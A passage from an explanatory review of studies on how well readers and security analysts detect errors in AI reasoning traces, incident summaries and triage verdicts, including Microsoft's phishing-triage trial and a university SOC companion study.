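| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
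| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |

The percentages for marking the right step exclude people who noticed nothing or couldn't choose a step. With everyone who saw a flawed trace included, participants marked the right step in 21 of 24 plain traces and 12 of 24 Plan-and-Solve traces.

In every format, people nearly always noticed when a trace was flawed. Across all six formats, they wrongly accepted 10 of 173 flawed traces (about 6%) and raised false alarms on 32 of 227 intact ones (14%). These counts are slightly generous because "I cannot determine" counted as noticing an error. The formats differed mainly in whether readers could say where the error was. Readers need to know that to correct an investigation, but they could decide whether to accept it without knowing the exact step.

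The differences between formats rest on very few trials. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% differ by three judgements, which could easily be chance. The difference between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 is less likely to be chance, but Lim and colleagues planted errors in only six plain traces and six Plan-and-Solve traces. If one or two of the Plan-and-Solve errors happened to be hard to locate, that would look like a weakness of the format.

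Participants also saw the same problem six times, with some versions correct, so they could compare traces in a way that the reader of a real report can't. Someone who read 24 − 5 = 21 in one trace and 24 − 5 = 19 in the next would know that at least one was wrong. The overall figures therefore probably overstate how often people would find an error in a single trace.

### Preference and performance

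Lim and colleagues emphasise a mismatch between the formats people liked and the ones that worked. Plan-and-Solve received the most votes for overall helpfulness but did poorly at helping people locate errors. The mismatch is weaker than this suggests, because Plan-and-Solve won by only 13 votes to 11, and participants rated the plain trace highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on it.

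They also judged the formats' particular strengths fairly well. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, the largest group, 16 of 50, chose the plain trace. Least-to-Most was the most popular choice for identifying where the reasoning went wrong, and it came second in the actual test. They seem not to have noticed that Least-to-Most also led them to report errors in correct traces.

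*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) offers a clearer test. It compared two formats on school arithmetic with 80 online participants. One group read ordinary step-by-step traces. The other read traces divided into labelled steps, each with the information needed to check it, and could click to see which earlier steps each one depended on. Participants rated the usefulness of the labelled traces at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary ones, and also found them easier to use.

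But they didn't judge the answers any better. Accuracy was 62% with the structured format and 68% with the ordinary one, a difference that chance could explain. The structured responses were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. A team that chooses a report format by asking its analysts which one they prefer could end up with one that doesn't help them judge answers.

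The 68% is surprisingly low given that Lim's participants noticed 94% of errors. Difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because much of Lim and colleagues' arithmetic came from the same collection of school problems. The most likely explanation is that Schröppel used mistakes the AI had made by itself. The model solved about 95% of the collection correctly, so the wrong answers came from the one problem in twenty that it got wrong. Those mistakes are probably more often misreadings of the question than arithmetic errors, in which case every calculation can be correct even though the answer is wrong.

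Each of Schröppel's participants judged four answers, two of which were wrong. In the group with ordinary traces, 19 of 43 people recognised neither mistake. In the structured group, 24 of 37 people recognised neither, so the group accepted at least 48 of 74 wrong answers, or 65%. The participants were educated adults checking school arithmetic, and the best performers could earn a bonus.

### Missing steps and confident language

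Some errors are harder for a reader to notice than a wrong sum. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of flaw in explanations of moral judgements. Each of 800 online workers saw a photograph, a short description of what was happening in it, and an AI's explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable.

Park and colleagues started with sound explanations. They left some intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

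| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Step missing | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking it against the photograph, but to spot a missing step they have to realise that something ought to be there. People also often fill gaps in one another's arguments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case overlooking its absence was reasonable.

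People who missed a flaw in the explanation agreed with the AI's judgement about as much as people who had read an intact explanation (an average of 4.1 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale). People who caught the flaw agreed less, with an average of 3.3.

The AI's conclusion also affected how people judged its reasoning. Park and colleagues had arranged for half the judgements to differ from the answer that the test's creators considered right. When the conclusion matched that answer, 4% of readers reported an error in an intact explanation and 55% in a contradictory one. When it didn't match, the figures were 27% and 82%. The gap between the two rates was 51 points in the first case and 55 in the second, so a conclusion that didn't match made readers report more errors, including ones that didn't exist, but barely improved their ability to tell sound reasoning from flawed.

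Something similar could happen in a SOC, where nearly all alerts are harmless. A reader who expects the verdict "benign" may accept a weak argument for it but object to an equally weak argument for "malicious".

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "definitely" and "obvious" in some and "might" and "perhaps" in others. Readers reported an error in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Their agreement with the conclusion and their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so the confident wording seems to have discouraged criticism without persuading readers.

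These three percentages appear to combine intact and flawed explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms about intact ones. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the effect was largest when a step was missing. The effect is a problem for investigation reports, which can sound certain without good reason, as in the false alarm about rebecca.blake's mail account.

### Why the results differ

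The experiments measured slightly different things, but four of them provide enough data to calculate the percentage of sound material participants accepted minus the percentage of flawed material they accepted. In Schröppel's experiment, half the answers were wrong, so this gap is twice the participants' accuracy, minus 100 percentage points.

| Experiment | What people judged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
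| Palod and colleagues, raw traces | Hard science problems, AI's own mistakes | 21 |
| Park and colleagues, missing steps | Moral judgements, planted errors | 24 |
| Schröppel, ordinary traces | School arithmetic, AI's own mistakes | 36 |
| Park and colleagues, contradictions | Moral judgements, planted errors | 54 |
| Lim and colleagues, all formats | Short, simple problems, planted errors | 80 |

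Readers' ability to solve the problem themselves clearly matters, but the kind of mistake seems to matter at least as much. The gap is 15 points larger for school arithmetic than for exam science, and 44 points larger for planted errors than for the AI's own arithmetic mistakes. In the moral experiment, where the task stayed the same, changing the kind of flaw changed the gap by 30 points. The experiments used different people, models and payments, so these differences are only a rough guide.

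It also matters whether readers can compare the explanation with something in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI explanations with science and engineering students on two tasks. One was answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test, and the other was choosing the missing picture in a pattern. The AI was right on six of every ten questions.

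On the logic questions, students who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones and accepted 63% of the right ones. Students who also saw an explanation corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers and accepted 89% of the right ones. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that reading an explanation can help people both correct wrong answers and accept right ones. The students with explanations scored 72.5% overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

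On the picture puzzles, students with a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group that had the AI's help, although the differences could be due to chance. In a smaller test on the same kind of puzzle, people saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy stayed at about 49% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

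Cohen and colleagues suggest that language may be the reason. An explanation of a logic question uses the same words as the question, so a reader can move between the two. An explanation of a pattern describes shapes in words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes. But the tasks also used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality. Each group also had only 20 people.

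### Carrying the results over to a security investigation

A single investigation contains both kinds of claim. Noticing that Claude's count of orphaned processes on McMahon's laptop changed was like finding the contradiction in a moral explanation. Recognizing a port scan in network records takes prior knowledge, much as checking the integral takes knowing the rule. A non-specialist reading that part of a report is closer to the high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study than to Lim's students.

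The facts in an investigation are also harder to reach. An arithmetic problem states everything the reader needs, and Park and colleagues' participants could look at the photograph. Even then, only two-thirds of them recognised an invented detail. Someone who reads that the Lisbon login came from the bookkeeper's company laptop, and can't open the login record, can judge whether the laptop would be good evidence but not whether the AI read the record correctly.

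People probably notice missing work in an investigation less often than the 39% detection rate suggests. Park and colleagues removed a step that the argument needed, so an attentive reader could notice a gap between one sentence and the next. A report on the Lisbon login that never mentions the mailbox settings has no such gap, because its argument about the laptop and the conference is complete without them.

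Wrong answers are also rarer in practice than in these experiments, so a larger share of the investigations a reader rejects will be sound. If 10 of 100 investigations are wrong, a reader who performs like the group that saw raw traces of science problems would catch four or five of them and reject about 22 of the 90 sound ones. A reader who performs as well as Lim's students would catch nine and reject about 13 sound ones.

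If only one investigation in 100 were wrong, even the second reader would reject about 14 sound ones for each wrong one they caught. Most of a careful reader's objections would then be mistaken, so a team that wanted to use them would need an easy way to check which were right.

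## How much does security expertise help in catching the AI's mistakes?

Analysts have knowledge that the students and online workers in those experiments didn't have. In studies of working analysts, they caught mistakes because they knew how attacks unfold, how detection software works and what is normal in their own organisation. But the studies don't show how many mistakes the analysts missed, and none gave the same flawed reports to people outside security. So expertise helps with some mistakes, but nobody knows how much it helps overall.

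### What experienced analysts objected to

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had ten or more years of experience. The study used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud break-ins, unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, exposed passwords or keys, malware and phishing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a short summary of each incident's ticket, the running record that analysts keep while they investigate. People had already investigated the incidents, so the AI only had to report their findings.

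Fifteen of the analysts read tickets and compared two summaries of each, labelled A and B. The AI had written one, and an analyst had written the other at the time. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 128 times (61%). They objected to inaccuracies in the AI summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and to missing critical details in 73 (35%).

Their objections drew on several kinds of knowledge:

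| Problem in the AI summary | What the analyst pointed out | What a reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| It implied that malware had been blocked before it ran | The first stage ran, and only the second was blocked | The ticket, and the idea that malware can run in stages |
| It gave the malware a name | The name was Google's codename for the incident | Familiarity with Google's naming habits |
| It said a project's owner was improving security | The ticket didn't mention this | The ticket |
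| It didn't say whether anyone had used an exposed key | There was no evidence of use | Knowing that this is a main question about any exposed key |

Anyone allowed to read the ticket could have caught the invented claim about the project's owner. The missing sentence about the key, like most omissions, is harder to notice without security expertise.

The human summaries also left out details. In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the AI summary for including details, many of which were missing from the human one. The AI had also been told to write only two or three sentences and avoid technical words, which probably explains some of its omissions. The two kinds of summary differed much more in accuracy, since analysts criticised the facts in the human summary only 9 times (4%).

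These percentages count analysts' complaints, so they aren't error rates. Each incident came up about four times, and nobody had a list of the errors it contained. The researchers who sorted the complaints couldn't check them, because the tickets were confidential. At least one complaint looks doubtful. An analyst accused a human-written summary of "many hallucinations", apparently believing an AI had written it.

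Gemini 1.5 Flash also dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the 35% and 42% are a poor guide to results with newer models.

### What changed when analysts edited the drafts

In a second experiment, analysts wrote summaries of incidents they hadn't seen, starting from a blank page or an AI draft. They reported correcting at least one fact in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%). They changed about a quarter of the text in the median draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance.

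Two analysts who hadn't taken part then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the original in 17 (11%). Kramer and colleagues conclude that AI help may produce better summaries. That is plausible, but the edited drafts had an advantage, because analysts had written the originals during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the participants were looking back at closed cases. The 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment would have been a fairer comparison.

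No one counted the errors that remained after editing. A judge who preferred the edited summary found it better overall, but it could still have contained an error that both the editor and the judge missed. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that tired analysts might let some errors through.

Seven participants preferred to start from an AI draft. Five preferred to work alone, mainly because they found checking the AI's facts tiring. One also valued the writing itself, because it forced them to step back and ask whether they had followed every lead. An analyst who only edits may lose that chance to notice a gap in the investigation.

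### An AI companion in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied analysts who checked an AI's own investigations of live alerts, whereas the Google analysts checked summaries of other people's work. During the 14-month study, two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC and built an AI companion for it. The companion searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device involved and drafts a report with a verdict. For most of the trial it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on the SOC's own hardware.

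Six other analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. Most of the SOC's analysts were students working part-time. To reduce the chance that wrong information would go unnoticed, its managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, all of whom had worked there for at least six months.

The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct how each of the AI's verdicts fared:

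| AI's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The AI and the analyst agreed on 72 tickets (67%). On 29, one was uncertain and the other wasn't. They reached opposite verdicts on seven, and each time the AI chose "malicious" and the analyst chose "benign".

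Much of what the analysts added was local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts they changed to "benign", 15 came from one kind of alert, about a Cloudflare service that can make a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. Each alert looked odd in isolation, but the analysts knew that such connections were ordinary at this university, where students run their own devices. A computer science student who had never worked in the SOC might have known this too.

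### The one clear error

Banstola and colleagues considered only one of the seven opposite verdicts a clear mistake by the AI. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a public website that tells visitors their internet address. A detection rule raised an alert because malware that steals passwords uses such sites, though harmless programs do too. As background, the alert linked to a page about one known password stealer, identified by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents.

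The companion looked up the hash and reported the malware as though it were on the computer. It named the malware and wrote that the computer's traffic matched the malware's behaviour, but in the same draft it also wrote that a search had found no matching program activity on that computer.

To catch this, the analyst had to know that the references in an alert explain why the rule exists, not what happened on the computer. The analyst also had to know what would count as evidence of infection, such as a log entry showing a file with that hash on that machine. A non-specialist checking the report might have looked up the hash, found that it did belong to malware and felt reassured, even though this didn't show that the malware was on the computer.

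The failed search was a clue that any careful reader could have noticed. But a reader who didn't know what the reference was for might have decided that the malware had hidden its traces.

Another mistake took much less expertise to catch. In a different ticket, the AI named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The invented address looked plausible because it had the same form as the ones the alert was about. The analyst caught the mistake by asking where the address had come from, which a non-specialist could also have done.

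### Why the caught errors don't reveal the missed ones

The discovery of the invented address shows that one analyst was vigilant on one ticket. Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that the analysts as a group stayed vigilant, but one caught error isn't enough to establish how often they caught the AI's mistakes. The records would contain one caught error if the AI had made one such error and the analysts had caught it (a catch rate of 100%), or if it had made ten and they had missed nine (10%).

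The researchers checked the records of all 108 tickets for fabricated claims, among other things, and recorded only this one, which is somewhat reassuring. But they didn't reinvestigate the alerts, so they had no independent way to find a wrong verdict that the analyst had accepted.

This matters most for the 38 "benign" verdicts, all of which the analysts accepted. They may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but if the AI had missed an attack and the analyst had agreed, the ticket would look the same as a correct one. The analysts had worked from the AI's draft before deciding, so their agreement wasn't an independent second opinion. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some tickets.

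An analyst may never see the report if a "benign" verdict closes the alert, as it does in the system that Tsegai and colleagues built.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Banstola and colleagues regarded the other six opposite verdicts as judgement calls. In five, the AI and the analyst disagreed about how much it mattered that an address had no record of abuse when its traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those, the analyst called the traffic benign because the firewall had already blocked it, while the AI called it malicious because of what it contained.

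Both answers are reasonable. "Malicious" makes sense if the question is whether someone tried to attack, and "benign" if the question is whether the university now has a problem. The AI therefore got 1 of its 30 "malicious" verdicts wrong if only the clear error counts, and 7 wrong if the analyst's verdict is always treated as correct.

Any study that uses experts' opinions as its answer key can count a difference of definition as a mistake. For example, a non-specialist would lose a point for disagreeing with the analyst about how to classify a blocked connection. To avoid this, researchers would have to define the verdicts in advance and use cases where they know what happened, such as attacks they staged themselves.

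Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Beyond the Syntax* when they asked ten experts to judge AI-written detection rules, which tell monitoring software which network traffic should raise an alert. DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote the rules, and the researchers removed those with made-up content or bad explanations before showing the experts four of the rest. Even so, the experts rated the rules correct in only 15 of 40 judgements (37.5%).

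Some of their objections were specific enough to look up. One expert, who reported only a year of experience, noticed that a rule checked port 22 for a program that uses port 2222. Another, who reported more than ten years, pointed out that a rule supposedly for detecting attacks on remote logins detected Windows file-sharing traffic instead.

Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that proficiency is "a critical factor" in checking rules, because the four experts with at least three years' experience were harsher. Those four rejected 11 of 16 rules (69%), and by subtraction, the other six rejected 14 of 24 (58%). If the experienced group had rejected two fewer rules, it would have had the lower rejection rate.

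The study doesn't show whether the experienced experts were more accurate or only stricter. It counted a rule as correct if the expert would have adopted it, and didn't compare the experts' judgements with how the rules performed on real traffic. Six experts accepted one rule and four rejected it. One thought it "should work fine", while another doubted that its method of tracking connections would work. Running the rule on recorded attacks and ordinary traffic could have settled the disagreement.

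### Novices and professionals with the same assistant

Two early Microsoft trials come closest to directly comparing novices with professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The first tested 149 people who were not required to have security expertise, in October 2023, and the second tested 147 security professionals over the following three months. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud. A randomly chosen half of each group had help from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work.

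Participants answered multiple-choice questions worth 15 points and wrote a summary of an incident. Microsoft's experts had listed 15 key facts that a good summary should include.

| Average score out of 15 | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, questions | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Professionals, questions | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Novices, key facts in summary | 5.89 | 10.61 |
| Professionals, key facts in summary | 4.67 | 6.95 |

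Copilot reduced the professionals' lead over novices on the questions from almost two points to less than a tenth of a point. Novices with Copilot did better than professionals without it. These results don't necessarily mean that Copilot nearly replaced expertise.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Edelman and colleagues point out that their tasks closely matched what Copilot was built to do, and that professionals had to work without their usual tools. The two groups also took part at different times, and some of their scores seem inconsistent. On questions about how to respond to an attack, professionals with Copilot averaged 2.97 out of 5, while novices with Copilot averaged 3.87. Novices are unlikely to be that much better at responding to attacks, so the questions or the participants' effort may have differed between the trials.

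More importantly, the trials rewarded people for getting right answers from the AI, but not for catching its mistakes. Participants could paste Copilot's summary straight into their own. The AI that graded the summaries counted the key facts and wasn't instructed to look for unsupported claims. A novice who pasted in a summary with ten key facts and two made-up claims would have earned the same content score as one who had removed the made-up claims.

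Novices also misjudged how much time Copilot saved them. They estimated 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. The true saving may have been larger, because some people in that group gave up and guessed, which shortened their times.

### The comparison that is still missing

Many people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) believe that expertise matters for catching AI errors. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each rated five risks from a list the researchers provided: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data, and overreliance on the AI's output.

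Participants in almost every interview rated overreliance highest, ahead of hallucination. They reasoned that a hallucination does harm when someone believes it, and that trusting a wrong "benign" verdict could mean missing an attack. They thought analysts with limited knowledge were more likely than senior analysts to trust the AI. But they also blamed habit, tiredness and time pressure, which affect senior analysts too, and a few admitted they didn't always check the AI's output themselves.

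Some said that only experts can reliably spot the AI's errors. Thurner and colleagues note that this conflicts with another common view, that AI is most useful to junior staff. One engineer was pleased that juniors in their SOC could search a knowledge base with AI instead of asking senior colleagues. If only experts can reliably spot the errors, those juniors are the people least able to check the answers they get.

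These are opinions about who catches errors, and one participant's example suggests that security expertise isn't always what matters. A SOC manager described an AI that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. As with the "clear_logs" task, whoever had set up the backups could have corrected the AI.

Expertise can also lead people to reject correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, novices relied too much on the AI, while experts sometimes dismissed its correct suggestions. Written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Experts working with the AI did no better than either the experts or the AI alone.

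If security analysts behave in the same way, overruling the AI will do more harm as the AI improves. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI investigations, an AI agent recognised 461 of 475 real attacks (97%), though it raised alarms about 85 of 319 harmless cases. *SIR-Bench* estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure detect 85% to 90% of attacks, but this is a general estimate, and those analysts didn't judge the same cases. Still, a reviewer who recognises fewer attacks than the AI could make the results worse by closing alerts that the AI had rightly escalated.

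Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without AI help. They would vary whether the AI showed its reasoning, sources or confidence. This would be a valuable test, but even the junior analysts would already work in security. Jajodia and colleagues recruited 14 people with varying amounts of SOC experience, but asked them to comment on the design of a benchmark, not to look for errors in investigations.

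As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given the same flawed security investigations to specialists and non-specialists. The results of such an experiment would probably depend heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted. Non-specialists who could open the ticket might do nearly as well as analysts at finding an invented promise or a web address with no source. They would probably do much worse with the malware hash from the alert's reference material. A technician from the organisation might do better than an outside analyst on the mistake about the nightly backups. A single average would hide these differences, so the researchers would need to report each kind of mistake separately.

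## Do analysts follow the AI when its verdict is wrong?

A 2025 Microsoft trial compared working analysts who saw an AI's verdicts on emails with analysts who worked without AI. When the AI wrongly labeled an attack harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as those without AI. When it wrongly labeled a harmless email an attack, both groups made that mistake about equally often.

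Missing an attack because an AI labeled it harmless is an example of automation bias, which takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as locking the bookkeeper's account because an AI wrongly attributed her Lisbon login to an intruder. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the AI didn't flag it, such as a forwarding rule in her mailbox that the analyst never looked for. Accepting a wrong verdict of "benign" resembles both, because the analyst follows wrong advice but takes no action.

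The idea comes largely from aviation, where researchers in the 1990s studied how pilots relied on cockpit automation. The usual reference is a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. They also described complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. An analyst with a queue of alerts has competing tasks most of the day. The review long predates today's language models, so it can't settle how people respond to a machine that gives reasons for its answer.

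*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how AI advice changed pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologists first estimated a figure on one side of a 25% threshold, then switched to the AI's side. In 38 of the 560, they switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong, a reported automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the pathologists must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

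### Microsoft's trial with phishing emails

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft's AI agent sorts the reported emails and closes the ones it judges harmless, as with other alerts.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this product with 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono, the sole author, works for the company. About a quarter of the analysts had less than a year's experience and about a third had more than three years. Each judged 25 emails, with access to screenshots, the full text, a list of links and any attachments. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

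- 52 worked without AI and saw the emails in random order
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching an explanation that suited the new verdict. For example, a phishing email imitating Microsoft 365 could receive the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Every queue contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

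Bono made sure that the false explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails. An analyst would have had little chance of noticing the mistake without examining the email itself.

### The headline gains

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and that their verdicts were up to 77% more accurate. Bono calculated both figures for the way the product would normally work. Analysts with the agent judged all 25 emails in the trial, but for these figures Bono counted only their decisions on emails the agent had flagged, used the agent's verdicts for the rest, and assumed that the agent made no mistakes.

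Bono attributes 83% of the speed gain to not reading harmless emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

The accuracy figure is an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks found) with precision, the share of emails called malicious that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Analysts without AI had an average precision of 0.42, so most of their alarms were false. With the agent, precision rose to 1.00, but this followed from the assumption that analysts would see only malicious emails, which made false alarms impossible.

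Bono also ran the calculation for an agent that makes mistakes, finding 80% of attacks and being right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts. The gain in attacks found per minute fell from 6.5 times to about 5 times, and the gain in F1 from 77% to 48%. Analysts confirmed 88% of the attacks that the agent flagged, so the overall share of attacks found was:

0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

Analysts without AI found 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. Bono had set out to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points, but the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better.

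### What happened when the agent was wrong

The results for all 25 emails are more useful for judging whether analysts follow wrong verdicts. The table compares how often analysts who saw the AI's verdict agreed with it and how often analysts without AI reached the same verdict.

| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
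| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Bono reasonably concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. They agreed with these verdicts only slightly more often than analysts without AI would have, and they spent 53% longer on malicious emails (2.8 minutes compared with 1.9, assuming the table mislabels minutes as seconds). But they still accepted more than half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. The agent probably didn't cause most of those errors, since nearly half of the analysts without AI also misjudged the same emails.

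Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The true difference could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 24 points higher, according to a simple calculation.

The wrong "benign" verdicts had a much clearer effect. Based on the percentages, 26 of 56 analysts missed the attack when the agent called it harmless, compared with 9 of 52 without AI, so the miss rate was 2.7 times as high. The same calculation puts the difference between 12 and 46 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

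The agent made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, but there is no sign in the table that it made them better at recognising which emails were harmless. If its verdicts and explanations had helped analysts tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the gap between agreement with right and wrong verdicts should have been wider with the agent than without it. The gap was 34 points in both groups for "malicious" verdicts, and for "benign" verdicts it was 40 points with the agent and 48 without. Because the analysts saw the verdict and explanation together, the trial can't show which of the two influenced them.

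The order of the emails may also have contributed. The attack that the agent missed always came after the five flagged emails, among 20 that the agent had called harmless. By then the analysts may have been tired or have stopped expecting attacks. Analysts without AI could see the same email at any point. The group that unknowingly used the agent's order could have helped to separate the effect of the order from other explanations, but Bono compares error rates only for the other two groups.

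Bono also does not report whether more experienced analysts were better at rejecting wrong "benign" verdicts. Analysts with less than a year's experience found more attacks overall, by 8 or 9 percentage points after adjustment. Bono suggests that they handle more phishing reports in their daily work. If so, recent practice with a task may matter more than years in the profession.

### Was it unreasonable to trust the agent?

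The analysts had good reason to trust a "benign" verdict. Bono had told them that about 95% of such verdicts were correct, and 19 of 20 in their queues were. They earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay also depended on speed.

On the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, the published rates imply these average scores:

| Approach | Harmless emails recognised | Attacks recognised | Points |
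|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12.4 of 19 | 0.83 of 1 | 15.7 |
| With the agent's verdicts | 16.3 of 19 | 0.54 of 1 | 18.5 |
| Accepting every "benign" verdict unread | 19 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 19.0 |

Accepting everything from the agent unread would have earned the highest score and taken almost no time, so the analysts who followed it weren't necessarily careless. Some may have been responding to the incentives.

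Whether following the agent's verdicts is good for a company depends on how much harm a missed attack does. Compared with analysts working alone, those who saw the verdicts correctly cleared about four more harmless emails per queue and missed about 0.29 more attacks. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. The scoring weighted an attack four times as heavily, but a false alarm may waste a few minutes, while one stolen password can let an attacker into a company. However, missed attacks are normally much rarer than one in 20 closed emails, which makes following the agent more attractive.

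More than half of the analysts caught the agent's wrong "benign" verdict. Analysts without AI caught 83%, so having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer might catch more, but it would also raise many more false alarms. Nobody catches a wrong verdict if the agent closes the email unseen, which weakens Bono's argument that companies should let it close harmless-looking emails without review because analysts who review them tend to agree with it anyway. The best argument for closing emails automatically is the time it saves.

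Analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied likewise rejected some of the AI's "malicious" verdicts but none of its "benign" ones, though the "benign" ones may all have been right.

Security workers may also be more cautious about "malicious" verdicts when "benign" ones need more caution. Bromiley told Help Net Security in *The best defense against AI attacks* that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. Microsoft's analysts already examined "malicious" verdicts fairly closely. Bromiley thinks people can learn in a classroom how these tools fail, but learn how much to doubt a particular output only through practice. Analysts get little practice with wrong "benign" verdicts, because they may never find out that a verdict they accepted was wrong.

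### An experiment with no reported AI mistakes

A second large experiment found that AI made analysts more accurate, but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch the AI's mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 security workers to investigate with either Dropzone AI's system or ordinary tools (*Beyond the Hype*, 2025). In *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study, though the company has also called it "independent". The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says its own researchers analysed the data and Dropzone AI supported the project without influencing its content.

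Participants investigated two simulated alerts. One was about access to files in S3, Amazon's online storage service. The other was about failed logins to Entra, Microsoft's login service, which suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

| | Ordinary tools | Dropzone AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage alert: correct conclusion | 68% | 97% |
| Storage alert: average time | 105 minutes | 58 minutes |
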